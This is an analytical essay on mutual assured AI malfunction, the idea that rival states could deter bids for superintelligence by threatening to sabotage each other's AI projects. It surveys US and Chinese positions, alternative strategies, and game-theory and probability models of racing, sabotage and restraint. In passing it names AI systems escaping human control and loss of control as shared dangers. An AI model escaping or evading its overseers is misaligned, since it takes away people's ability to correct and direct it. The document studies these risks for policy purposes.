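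William Hartung, an arms policy analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, objected that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. He also thought it would be extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might or might not use them in future. The second objection applies to any preventive attack, but it is especially strong for AI because a data centre built for office software could later run automated research, whereas a uranium enrichment plant has few uses.

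Planning for a strike can have effects even if no president orders one. Chinese officials who read that an American think tank wants the Pentagon to prepare for attacks on their data centres may conclude that conflict is more likely than they had thought. In Burdette and Demelash's framework, this belief would give China more reason to attack. It would also give China a reason to bury and disperse its data centres, which would make American strikes less effective.

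### How China sees American AI

Chinese reactions to Stokes's proposal were hostile. In a video from the Shanghai news outlet 看看新闻, *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, said that talk of attacking Chinese data centres showed that the United States was rattled. 华侨网 acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but argued that discussing strikes openly damages relations. It summarised Beijing's position as a belief that AI should serve people, that humans must keep control of its military uses, and that countries should not turn technology into a weapon or a contest between blocs.

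Public statements like these reveal little about how China would respond to an American project on the verge of superintelligence. China's leaders may not be thinking about AI in terms of superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

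Such doubts make a Chinese attack less likely for now, because a government is unlikely to risk war over a technology it does not expect to work. But if American models kept improving until the doubts became hard to sustain, China's leaders could change their minds late, with little time to consider milder responses. They would also have put less effort into catching up with the same approach.

Some Chinese scholars emphasise the dangers that China and the United States share. A publication from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing acknowledges that no major power wants to fall behind in AI. But it argues that AI-assisted hacking, biological research and autonomous weapons could cause instability that spreads across borders, so AI safety should be on the agenda when Chinese and American leaders meet.

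The US and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. AI was also among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

Michael Mazarr of RAND would build on contacts of this kind instead of threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he calls MAIM compelling but proposes that great powers rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Restraint and assurance face the difficulty Delaney describes, because each government would have to trust promises the other might break once it was stronger. Resilience requires less trust, because a government can protect its own data centres and power supplies whatever its rival intends. The rival might still suspect the government of protecting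 a bid for superintelligence.

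## Would the threat of sabotage make a state hold back?

Mutual assured AI malfunction is supposed to discourage, or at least slow, bids for superintelligence. For that to happen, the leading state must both believe that its rivals would sabotage its project and prefer holding back to carrying on and taking the damage.

### Stopping and being stopped

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would make a state hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that halting AI development has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its programme either way.

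If anything, stopping looks worse than carrying on. A state that stops is certain to lose its project, whereas sabotage might fail, and would probably only delay the project if it worked. Stopping when the rival doesn't would also give the rival a chance to take the lead.

Deterrence by denial can still work in such cases if the attempt itself would bring heavy losses or spending. Calling off a hopeless invasion saves thousands of soldiers. An AI developer would save much less by calling off a bid for superintelligence, because it would have bought many of the same chips anyway to serve its customers.

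The objection is weaker if the red line is narrow and the sabotage does widespread damage. Suppose a developer only has to keep people in charge of its AI research. If it complies, it can go on selling chatbots and designing drugs, businesses it would lose if it refused and a missile destroyed its data centre. But a rival is most willing to carry out mild attacks, such as a hack that spoils only the forbidden research. These are the least useful as threats because they take away little more than the developer would have given up by complying.

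In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. The threat of attack could therefore lead the state that is ahead to speed up. It could also encourage secrecy. Delaney observes that if American leaders expected China to attack and expected to back down, their best policy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

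Delaney puts the chance that the United States would back down at about 60 per cent, assuming that China feared losing its place as a great power and was already attacking American AI projects. He argues that most Americans care little about dominating the world and would care a great deal about avoiding a nuclear war. China might also make backing down easier by limiting its own AI, since a government frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits if the United States did too. If China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would be more likely to escalate.

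Pride could make it harder for the United States to hold back. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents of a settlement to call it weak and accuse the government of giving in to blackmail. A president could avoid some of this criticism by presenting a slowdown as a response to American safety concerns. Washington might also not take China's threat seriously, because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

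### Pressure that slows a project

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. If a rival were pursuing superintelligence at any cost, they argue, other states would still move up the escalation ladder.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to make the rival spend money and effort on protecting its project even if nobody attacks it, which would leave less for research. They also think the rival would have a reason to choose safer methods if the threats applied mainly to an intelligence recursion. If it fortified its project while refusing inspections and talks, they argue, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could justify more serious measures.

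The second effect is probably the most valuable. A developer may be unwilling to give up superintelligence but willing to reach it more slowly, with people still directing the research. It would lose only some speed, so the threat would not have to be very frightening. But rivals would have to tell the slower method from the faster one, which is hard from outside.

The last effect is much more doubtful, because states have ordinary reasons to protect data centres. The United Arab Emirates began planning to disperse and bury its AI campus after Iran bombed Amazon's sites. American companies need better security against thieves, as the MAIM proposal itself recommends. Threats of sabotage would give every developer another reason to fortify, and the rivals who made those threats could then mistake the defences for a bid for dominance.

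Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a state would carry on whatever the consequences once it expected this kind of response. But in their reply they defend a weaker claim than the original proposal, in which no power would dare attempt a strategic monopoly.

### When the winner takes all

*The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is far more pessimistic about deterrence. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and gave way to a stalemate. The essay argues that the first state's monopoly on AGI could last almost for ever, and that the loser would not survive as an independent power. Each state would therefore rather launch an unfinished and unsafe system than let its rival launch first.

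The Lowy Institute essay calls the resulting situation the "suicide region". Both governments know that the technology may cause a catastrophe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Only the winner would gain supremacy, while everyone would share the risk of extinction. The essay argues that states in this race would accept a 50 per cent risk of disaster, even though nobody in an ordinary market would build a product with that chance of exploding.

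The argument for racing is strongest if each state expects its rival to race regardless. A state that holds back then gives up its chance of winning and removes only part of the danger, since its rival may still cause the same catastrophe. Racing looks much less sensible if holding back would persuade the rival to hold back too.

A state in the suicide region could also try to sabotage its rival. The higher the stakes, the more reason it would have to do so, and the more credible its threat would be. But higher stakes would also make the leading state more willing to put up with sabotage, so the threat would be less likely to deter it. If its leaders believed that the loser would lose everything, they would not give up over a six-month delay or the loss of a few data centres.

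The belief that the winner would take everything may be wrong. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Mitre and colleagues, thinks a state with AGI would have only limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could respond to any serious demand by risking nuclear war. If he is right, the winner would still gain a great deal.

Mazarr sees little sign that either government thinks it is in such a race. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, advises the leading state, if its rival is already nervous, not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring. He admits that the US government has little control over this, because AI companies attract investment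 by making large claims.

### Protect the project and promise to retaliate

The leading state could instead try to deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would harden its AI projects, hide their progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The strategy would also preserve the chance of an American victory, which some policymakers may not want to give up.

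Mueller identifies problems with each half of the strategy. Protection costs money at once, whether or not an attack ever comes, and it can slow down the work it protects. An AI industry also has many weak points, including power lines, chip factories and the researchers themselves, so an attacker can look for ones the defenders have missed. Some attacks are also very cheap. Poor odds discourage an army from invading because invasions are expensive, but a hacker who loses almost nothing by failing can keep trying.

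To deter an attack, retaliation has to hurt the attacker more than the attack helped it. If China destroyed an American data centre and the United States destroyed a Chinese one in return, China might be pleased with the result. Mueller compares this to a losing chess player gladly trading a rook for the opponent's queen. The United States would therefore have to threaten something more valuable than China's AI projects, and China might doubt that an American president would carry out that threat over a damaged data centre.

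American nuclear policy slightly reduces the doubt. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said it might use nuclear weapons in response to significant non-nuclear attacks, including attacks on civilian infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney take this to cover a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. In its 2022 review, the Biden administration declined to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, partly because rivals were developing non-nuclear ways to do strategic damage. Neither administration specified how much damage would prompt a nuclear response, and each new president can change the policy.

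China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If it kept that promise, it would not launch a nuclear strike in response to the bombing of a data centre, although American planners might not want to rely on that.

States do not always carry out threats of nuclear retaliation. Under its published doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on sites that its nuclear forces depend on, but it did not do so when Ukraine attacked its nuclear-capable bombers. Mueller thinks that nuclear arsenals do much to discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure, but that there must be a level of damage below which nobody expects a nuclear response. A saboteur would try to keep the damage below that level.

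A government can make a limited threat more believable by making public commitments that its leaders would be embarrassed to abandon. Mueller also mentions placing likely targets near civilians, so that an attack looks more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues instead advise building data centres far from cities.

Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. The United States would know who had fired a volley of missiles at it, since its sensors would track them and very few states could launch them, but it might never be sure who had bribed a technician or corrupted a training run. Attacks that are easy to hide will often do less damage, though, so a state that threatens retaliation may be exposed mainly to attacks it could recover from.

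### Deterring the deterrer

These threats could deter the saboteur instead of the leader. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear war. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the United States might see an attack on it as more hostile than China intended. If China had to worry about these risks even when planning a cyberattack, the United States could continue its project without much fear of sabotage.

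The opposite could happen too. Suppose the United States announced that it would move all its leading AI projects underground within two years and answer any later attack with overwhelming force. If China feared American superintelligence, it would learn that it had two years left to attack. Until the move was finished, the projects would look more threatening than before and still vulnerable.

The promise of retaliation could discourage China from using those two years, but it is least reliable if China's leaders think doing nothing will also ruin them. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941. After the United States cut off Japan's oil that summer, Japan's leaders saw their reserves running down and attacked a much stronger country, although some of them doubted they could win a long war. To make its threats work, the American government would have to convince China's leaders that their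 country could live safely with American superintelligence.

Mueller warns that the tools for protecting, threatening and reassuring can undermine one another. A state cannot make its AI as safe as possible from attack and also reassure its rivals by leaving it exposed. Sharing technology to reduce suspicion also makes the rival more capable. Weapons for retaliation can look like weapons for a first strike. A state that protects its project by destroying its rival's means of attack is itself carrying out a preventive attack. Some measures, such as getting better at identifying hackers or keeping spare capacity, involve less of a trade-off because they make an attack less rewarding without threatening anyone much.

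### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy made up mostly of such measures in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever gets there first, rather than stake its security on winning. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gave its rivals, but they don't propose slowing AI down.

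Frelinger and Mueller draw on American planning in the Cold War. In the 1960s, the defence secretary Robert McNamara and his staff decided that the United States must be able to ride out a surprise Soviet nuclear attack with enough weapons left to destroy half of Soviet industry and 20 to 25 per cent of the population, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. The percentages were fairly arbitrary, but a government with such forces could wait before responding to an alarming radar signal. Frelinger and Mueller want states to show similar patience about AI. A state that expects to withstand its rival's next advance has less reason to bomb a laboratory to prevent it.

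An anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes the plan in more detail. Frelinger and Mueller would create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI so the government could spot dangerous uses of AI and develop countermeasures quickly. They call the strategy relatively cheap. They reject MAIM because large attacks on AI infrastructure could start a catastrophic war, and because states cannot reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI.

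The blog post also argues against an all-out sprint. A sprint makes sense only if the United States gets to AGI first, gains a large advantage quickly and keeps it, while rivals refrain from attacking and society copes with the disruption. Each condition may be plausible, but a policy that needs all five is fragile. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time.

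Its anonymous author objects that the plan has the same intelligence problem as MAIM. If analysts can't tell when a rival is nearing AGI, it is unclear why they would spot dangerous uses of AI in time. A new weapon often leaves more evidence than a line of research does, which partly answers the objection. A state that invented a better missile interceptor would still have to test it and build hundreds of them, but a cyberweapon might give no warning.

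The author also thinks resilience could slow American AI research, since it means spreading out and duplicating data centres. And China might see American hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance. A leader that fortifies its projects and threatens retaliation faces the same problem, although Rideout would give China less cause for alarm because racing is not part of it.

Suppose China began an intelligence recursion and was a few months from a decisive advantage. Under Rideout, the United States would not attack, but its new agencies would try to develop countermeasures as fast as China developed weapons. They might manage this if China's acceleration were modest, or if China needed years to build what its AI had designed. If Chinese research were moving ten times as fast, the countermeasures would soon be out of date. The anonymous author makes a similar objection, that a state riding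 out rapid self-improvement may only be postponing its defeat.

Resilience would still help in less extreme cases. A RAND analysis suggests that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they were better at withstanding accidents and disruption. A state that rushed to be first might have more accidents and disruption to withstand. Mueller's expected timeline is also a reason for patience. In 2025 he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumed that armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. The recent acceleration at leading laboratories makes his assumption about when AGI will arrive less safe, but it has much less bearing on how long absorbing it would take.

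If the United States were the one approaching a decisive advantage, Rideout would do little for China. A more resilient American industry would be harder to sabotage, leaving China fewer ways to stop the American advance. China could adopt a similar strategy, but its laboratories would have to build their defences with less computing power and weaker AI.

### Mazarr's promise not to attack

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He calls his plan "Resilient Equilibrium" and describes the promise as a mirror image of MAIM. The United States would make it a formal doctrine and be open about its military posture. It would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that China did not expect to be the next target, and would cooperate with China against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

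Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He would therefore back promises with intelligence about foreign AI projects, the ability to trace attacks, and enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. He puts the most emphasis on resilience, which includes hidden and dispersed AI infrastructure, much better cybersecurity, and a population and public services that could keep going during a major disruption.

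He thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Peace then depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes threatening a first strike a permanent policy. His own plan aims to preserve many ways to retaliate, so that no state could expect to attack with superintelligence and escape the consequences.

The plan depends on a forecast of how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, and in some fields long before others. A state might have superhuman AI programmers while its biologists were still waiting for the results of slow experiments. Discoveries would still have to be tested and products manufactured, which would give rivals time to respond. He worries more about a series of separate dangers, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI that escapes control, and neither state could remove those by bombing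 the other.

Some parts of the plan conflict. If the United States invests heavily to avoid falling behind, China may see this as racing. Spying on Chinese laboratories could make American promises less reassuring. Mueller notes that when a state's words and actions don't match, rivals tend to believe the actions. He also finds that rewards work best when they continue for as long as both sides behave well, so regular cooperation against terrorism might build more trust than a single declaration.

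Mazarr concedes that the calm could end if one profound threshold appeared and a government faced strategic defeat. He expects his plan's "shock absorbers" to help then. They probably would if the alarm were false, or if the leader's advantage were smaller than its rival feared. A government confident of its defences and its ability to retaliate could wait for better evidence, whereas one relying on sabotage might feel it had to act at once.

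They would help much less if the leader really was about to gain a decisive advantage. The other state would soon be unable to retaliate, and the leader's promise of restraint would be hardest to trust then.

The state that was behind would still have its hackers and missiles, even if it had promised not to attack. If Chinese leaders learned that an American project would produce superintelligence within three months and did not believe American assurances, they might break their promise and attack. By then, the United States might be so resilient to smaller attacks that China would have to choose between a much larger one and none.

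## What do game theory and probability estimates predict?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Researchers have used it to work out when states would race for AGI, hold back or sabotage each other. Delaney has instead put rough probabilities on the steps of the argument for MAIM. All of these results depend on how much each state values each outcome. This section starts with a case simple enough to work out by hand.

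### A worked illustration

Suppose a state gains $V$ if its AI project succeeds, loses $L$ if a rival sabotages the project, and gets $H$ if it holds back. Sabotage works with probability $s$. The state races if

$$(1-s)V - sL > H.$$

With the invented values $V = 100$, $L = 10$ and $H = 20$, racing is worth $100 - 110s$, which is less than 20 only if sabotage works more than about 73 per cent of the time. If sabotage did more damage, so that $L$ were 100, that threshold would fall to 40 per cent.

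Setting $H$ at 20 assumes that the rival holds back too. If the rival would carry on and win, holding back might be worth $-100$. Racing is never worth less than $-10$, so in that case the state would race whatever the value of $s$, even if it were certain to lose its project.

A real government would be unsure what its rival would do. Suppose it thinks that if it holds back, its rival will win with probability $w$, so that $H = 20 - 120w$. When $w$ reaches one in four, $H$ is $-10$, and holding back is no better than losing the project to sabotage. A government that thinks $w$ is higher than that will race regardless of the threat of sabotage.

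These figures treat sabotage as a small loss. If the rival would also win after wrecking the state's project, $L$ would be about 110. Sabotage could then deter a state that expected its rival to race, but only if it worked more than 95 per cent of the time. At realistic levels of reliability, threats work only if each state expects the other to hold back.

### The RAND race model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the decision to race, leaving out sabotage. Two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them develops AGI. The winner receives a payoff of $A$, and the other country receives $B$, which reflects that it can still use the technology once it spreads.

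If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability $x$, less than one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by $c$, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI, terrorists using it to make weapons, or a war between great powers.

With the invented values $A = 100$, $B = 20$ and $x = 0.2$, one country's expected payoffs are:

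| Its own pace | Its rival's pace | Payoff if $c = 10$ | Payoff if $c = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Fast | Baseline | 74 | 54 |
| Baseline | Fast | 26 | 6 |
| Fast | Fast | 50 | 30 |

When $c$ is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating no matter what its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have gotten 60 each if both had kept to the baseline pace.

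When $c$ is 30, a country prefers the baseline pace if its rival chooses it too, but still prefers to accelerate if its rival accelerates. The game now has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Both countries may be cautious or both may race, depending on what each expects of the other. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. In general, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

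$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before it counts the danger. It comes to 24 here.

A second version of the model has many rounds. In each round there is a probability $p$ that AGI does not arrive, and the countries meanwhile earn something from ordinary AI. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual caution is stable when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c] < C - F,$$

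where $C$ is what a country earns per round when both are cautious and $F$ is what it would earn by accelerating alone. With $c = 10$, the bracket equals 14. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, $C$ has to exceed $F$ by about 1.6. If the chance is 50 per cent, $C$ has to exceed $F$ by 14. Caution is therefore hardest to sustain when AGI is close. It's also unclear why $C$ would exceed $F$ at all, since a developer that releases better models sooner can usually expect to earn more from them.

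Countries are more likely to cooperate if they can react to each other's choices. Suppose both stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If AGI is distant enough, neither has reason to accelerate first as long as two cautious countries do better before it arrives than two accelerating ones. But a country can only punish acceleration it notices, so Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs ways to verify what the other side is doing.

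Their model leaves out sabotage, but we can add it by assuming that a country that accelerates loses $k$ to sabotage. With the shared danger $c$ still at 10, mutual caution becomes stable if $k$ is more than 14, and caution is the better choice even against a rival that accelerates if $k$ is more than 24. Raising $c$ could never achieve this second result, because a cautious country also suffers from its rival's recklessness. This counts in MAIM's favour, since sabotage can be aimed at the country that is racing. However, the calculation assumes that the saboteur can identify that country and loses nothing by attacking it.

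### Root's game of sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Their economies grow most if they cooperate. In a single round, however, each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so they sabotage each other and both lose growth.

That is a worse result than MAIM is supposed to produce. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will make states hold back, so nobody has to carry it out. Root's one-round equilibrium looks more like the tabletop exercises Abecassis described, in which players secretly damaged each other's projects and kept going. Slower growth isn't necessarily bad if the race itself is dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* counts slowing both sides down as an advantage of mutual deterrence over a race, which speeds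 them up.

Root then adds complications one at a time, including the possibility that AGI might bring powerful new weapons that upset the military balance. This makes competition fiercer, presumably because the country that comes second now risks its security as well as some growth.

Repeating the game also makes matters worse, even though repetition often helps players cooperate because anyone who cheats can expect to be punished later. A likely explanation is that a breakthrough could end the game by making one country dominant, leaving the other no later round in which to punish it. Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful about repetition, but only when AGI is far away and caution brings large benefits in the meantime.

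The option of a pre-emptive strike also adds to the instability, much as missiles on open launch pads do, because each country has to worry that its rival will attack first.

In the last addition, by contrast, Root lets dangers such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to other actors build up over time. If these dangers become large enough, the two countries may have reason to cooperate, particularly on keeping the most dangerous AI from spreading.

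### Does a shared catastrophe restrain anyone?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared danger may not slow a race that has already begun. Here is a simplified version of the argument. A state expects its rival to deploy AGI very soon. Whoever deploys first wins a prize $V$, but there is a probability $r$ of a disaster that costs everyone $D$. The state's expected payoffs are

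$$\text{deploy first: } (1-r)V - rD, \qquad \text{wait: } -rD.$$

Since $rD$ appears in both payoffs, it doesn't affect the choice. With $V$ at 100 and $r$ at 50 per cent, deploying first is better by 50 whether the loss from disaster, $D$, is a thousand or a million.

Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". It is the mathematical basis for the "suicide region" that the Lowy Institute essay described, in which states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it on average. A bigger possible disaster makes the region larger, because more deployments then have an expected loss while the incentive to deploy stays the same. Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not work as warnings, since the winner would still take everything.

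This seems to contradict the RAND model, in which a large enough $c$ makes caution stable. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race starts, when each side might still hold back, whereas his own model assumes that the rival is accelerating. The two results are compatible, because in the table above, a country whose rival is already accelerating does better by 24 if it accelerates too, whether $c$ is 10 or 30.

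Tan's result also assumes that the disaster is equally likely whether or not a state waits, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose the rival would take more care if nobody were chasing it, and the risk fell from 50 to 30 per cent. Waiting would then be better whenever the disaster cost more than 250. A government that thinks its restraint would make its rival even somewhat safer therefore has a reason to consider how bad the disaster would be when deciding whether to wait.

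Tan suggests two remedies. One is to impose a private penalty on whoever deploys unsafe AGI, which works like the targeted sabotage $k$ in the RAND example. The other is to share the winner's prize. In that example, with $c$ at 10, the winner would have to give the other country about 23 of its 100 before mutual caution became stable, which would cut the gap between them from 80 to about 33. But a state that had become dominant could refuse to share, and no court could collect the penalty from it.

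Other researchers think racing is already a mistake for both sides. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two beliefs that might lead the United States to race: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states put their own survival first. They argue that, if both are true, a race would make great-power war and loss of control more likely and would undermine liberal democracy. Each state should therefore prefer restraint as long as its rival is restrained too, a situation they call a "trust dilemma".

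*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between racing and pausing, and calculates how harmful a race would have to be for a moratorium to serve each state's interest. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. But two states in a trust dilemma can still end up racing, because racing is rational for a state that expects its rival to race. Convincing both governments that a race is dangerous would not be enough unless each also believed the other was convinced.

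A forum post called *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* distinguishes building nuclear weapons from using them. In its example, a state loses 1 by building them, but can take 2 from its rival if it gets them first. A state that builds alone therefore gains 1, while two states that both build lose 1 each. Each still builds, because it would lose 2 if only its rival had weapons. Using the weapons is usually a trust dilemma, since neither side wants a nuclear war if the other will keep the peace. MAIM has to stop states from building something, which is harder if building is a prisoner's dilemma.

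### Why an expected shift in power can cause a war

Two states may fight even if both know the odds and would prefer a peaceful deal. James Fearon explained why in the 1990s, and political scientists call the reason the commitment problem.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 15. The stronger state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 45 to it and 25 to its rival. Both would do better by splitting the 100, with 60 for the stronger state and 40 for its rival.

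Now suppose the rival will have much better AI in a year, and the stronger state's chance of winning will drop to 20 per cent. The rival could then insist on a new split that left the other side with only 20. Fighting now is worth 45, so the stronger state attacks while it still can. If $p_1$ is its chance of winning now, $p_2$ its chance later, and $k$ the cost of war as a fraction of what is at stake, it prefers war when

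$$p_1 - p_2 > k.$$

The rival would gladly promise never to ask for more than 40, because it expects only 25 from a war. But everyone knows it could break that promise once it was stronger. The war happens because nothing can hold the rival to a deal that both sides want.

AI could make $p_1 - p_2$ unusually large. But nuclear weapons that would survive an attack limit this difference by keeping $p_2$ from falling very far, since a state that is weaker in every other respect can still threaten to destroy its enemy's cities. They also make $k$ enormous.

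Fearon relies on the second effect in his chapter of the collection by Mitre and colleagues. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more may therefore win even if it is weaker. He concludes that a decisive shift from AGI is too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or pre-emptive attacks. The argument depends on the arsenals staying secure, because $k$ and $p_2$ would both fall sharply if AI could disarm a nuclear power.

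The rising state may not need a fully credible promise to prevent a war. In the example above, suppose the stronger state thinks the rising state will either keep the 60–40 split or cut the stronger state's share to 20. The stronger state should attack only if it puts the chance of the cut above 37.5 per cent. Reassurance that lowered its estimate from 50 per cent to 30 per cent would therefore prevent an attack.

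*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about whether the United States could promise not to abuse a decisive advantage over other countries. If rivals were very confident that the United States would gain and abuse such an advantage, making the promise believable would take great effort and probably technical breakthroughs. Rivals are more likely to be unsure, according to the paper, and more modest measures might then keep their fear below the level that leads to war.

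Delaney suggests one such measure, which is to build AI systems that refuse to help the United States overthrow foreign governments and that block any attempt to create a successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would restrict itself in this way. He also points out that a dominant United States might leave China alone out of self-interest, because a confrontation would use up resources, end profitable trade and risk a strike with any nuclear weapons China had left.

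### Delaney's 25 per cent

Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three steps, with the United States in the lead:

1. China expects to lose its place as a great power, or its Communist government, if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney gives this a probability of 70 per cent.
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months. He gives this 60 per cent.
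3. If both of those happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives this 60 per cent as well.

Multiplying them gives $0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$. The same figures also imply how likely the other outcomes are:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
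| China causes the delay and the United States refuses to back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

The most dangerous outcome, with a probability of 17 per cent, is that China's attacks cause a serious delay but the United States does not give way. The United States might then retaliate, or rebuild and carry on. On these numbers, if the attacks do cause a serious delay, there is a two in five chance of this outcome.

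The table omits the best outcome for MAIM, in which the United States holds back because it fears an attack and China therefore has no need to attack. In that case, the second step would be false even though deterrence had worked. Delaney allows for such restraint elsewhere, but a definition that requires actual attacks excludes it, so 25 per cent may underestimate how often MAIM would restrain the leader.

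### How the steps affect one another

Delaney multiplies the figures after "taking these three premises as largely independent". He doesn't strictly need that assumption, because he estimates the second probability for cases in which the first premise is true, and the third for cases in which the first two are. Such figures can be multiplied even if the premises are closely connected, as long as the estimates take the connections into account. If they were only estimates of how likely each premise is on its own, the chance of all three being true could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent, depending on how the premises are connected.

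Some connections between the steps make them more likely to occur together. The more firmly China's leaders expect to be disempowered, the further they will go to prevent it. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects strong retaliation. It would therefore attack mainly when it thought the United States was likely to back down, and it would sometimes be right. Fear of losing control of AI would make every step more likely, since it would give China a reason to attack and the United States a reason to accept a slowdown.

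Other connections make one step less likely when another is more likely. If superintelligence would decide which country dominated the world, China would have a strong reason to attack, but the United States would have an equally strong reason not to give up. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also doubts that China or the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If attacks have to be that large to work, they are also the least likely to make the victim back down.

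A war over Taiwan would make one step more likely and another less likely. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Delaney says that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. But a president already at war with China would probably find it harder to back down.

What the two governments fear affects the result more than a small error in any one of Delaney's estimates, as some invented figures illustrate. These figures keep the first step at 70 per cent. If both governments mainly fear losing control of AI, the other two steps might each be 80 per cent likely, and the product is about 45 per cent. If both mainly want to win, China might be 80 per cent likely to attack effectively and the United States only 30 per cent likely to back down, and the product is about 17 per cent.

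### Changing the assumptions

The RAND model assumes that both countries see the danger in the same way. If one instead thinks $c$ is 10 and the other thinks it is 30, the less worried country accelerates whatever the other does. The more worried one then does better by accelerating too, since 30 is more than 6. A single government that underestimates the danger is therefore enough to start a race. Doubts about the prize make a race less likely, because a government that sees little difference between coming first and second has little reason to hurry.

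Abraham and colleagues mention several other changes that would alter their results. Coming second might be better than coming first if the follower can learn cheaply from the leader, as Chinese developers have done by training on the answers of American models. A country that rushes might also cause accidents and a public backlash that slow it down. In either case, countries could lose their reason to race and much of their reason for sabotage.

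Two racing countries might also create far more danger than one. Suppose the shared harm is 10 if one country accelerates but 40 if both do. Two racing countries would then get only 20 each, less than the 26 that a country gets by staying cautious while its rival races. Each would want to race only if the other won't, which is an exception to the rule that a state should always race against a racing rival. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. The exception offers little reassurance, because the side that first convinces the other that it will not stop has the advantage.

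In most of the other cases, a state's willingness to hold back depends on whether it expects its rival to do the same. This is true when the shared danger is large, when the states can respond to each other over many rounds, and when a state faces moderately reliable sabotage. The case for being able to check on a rival is therefore stronger than the case for any particular number in the models.

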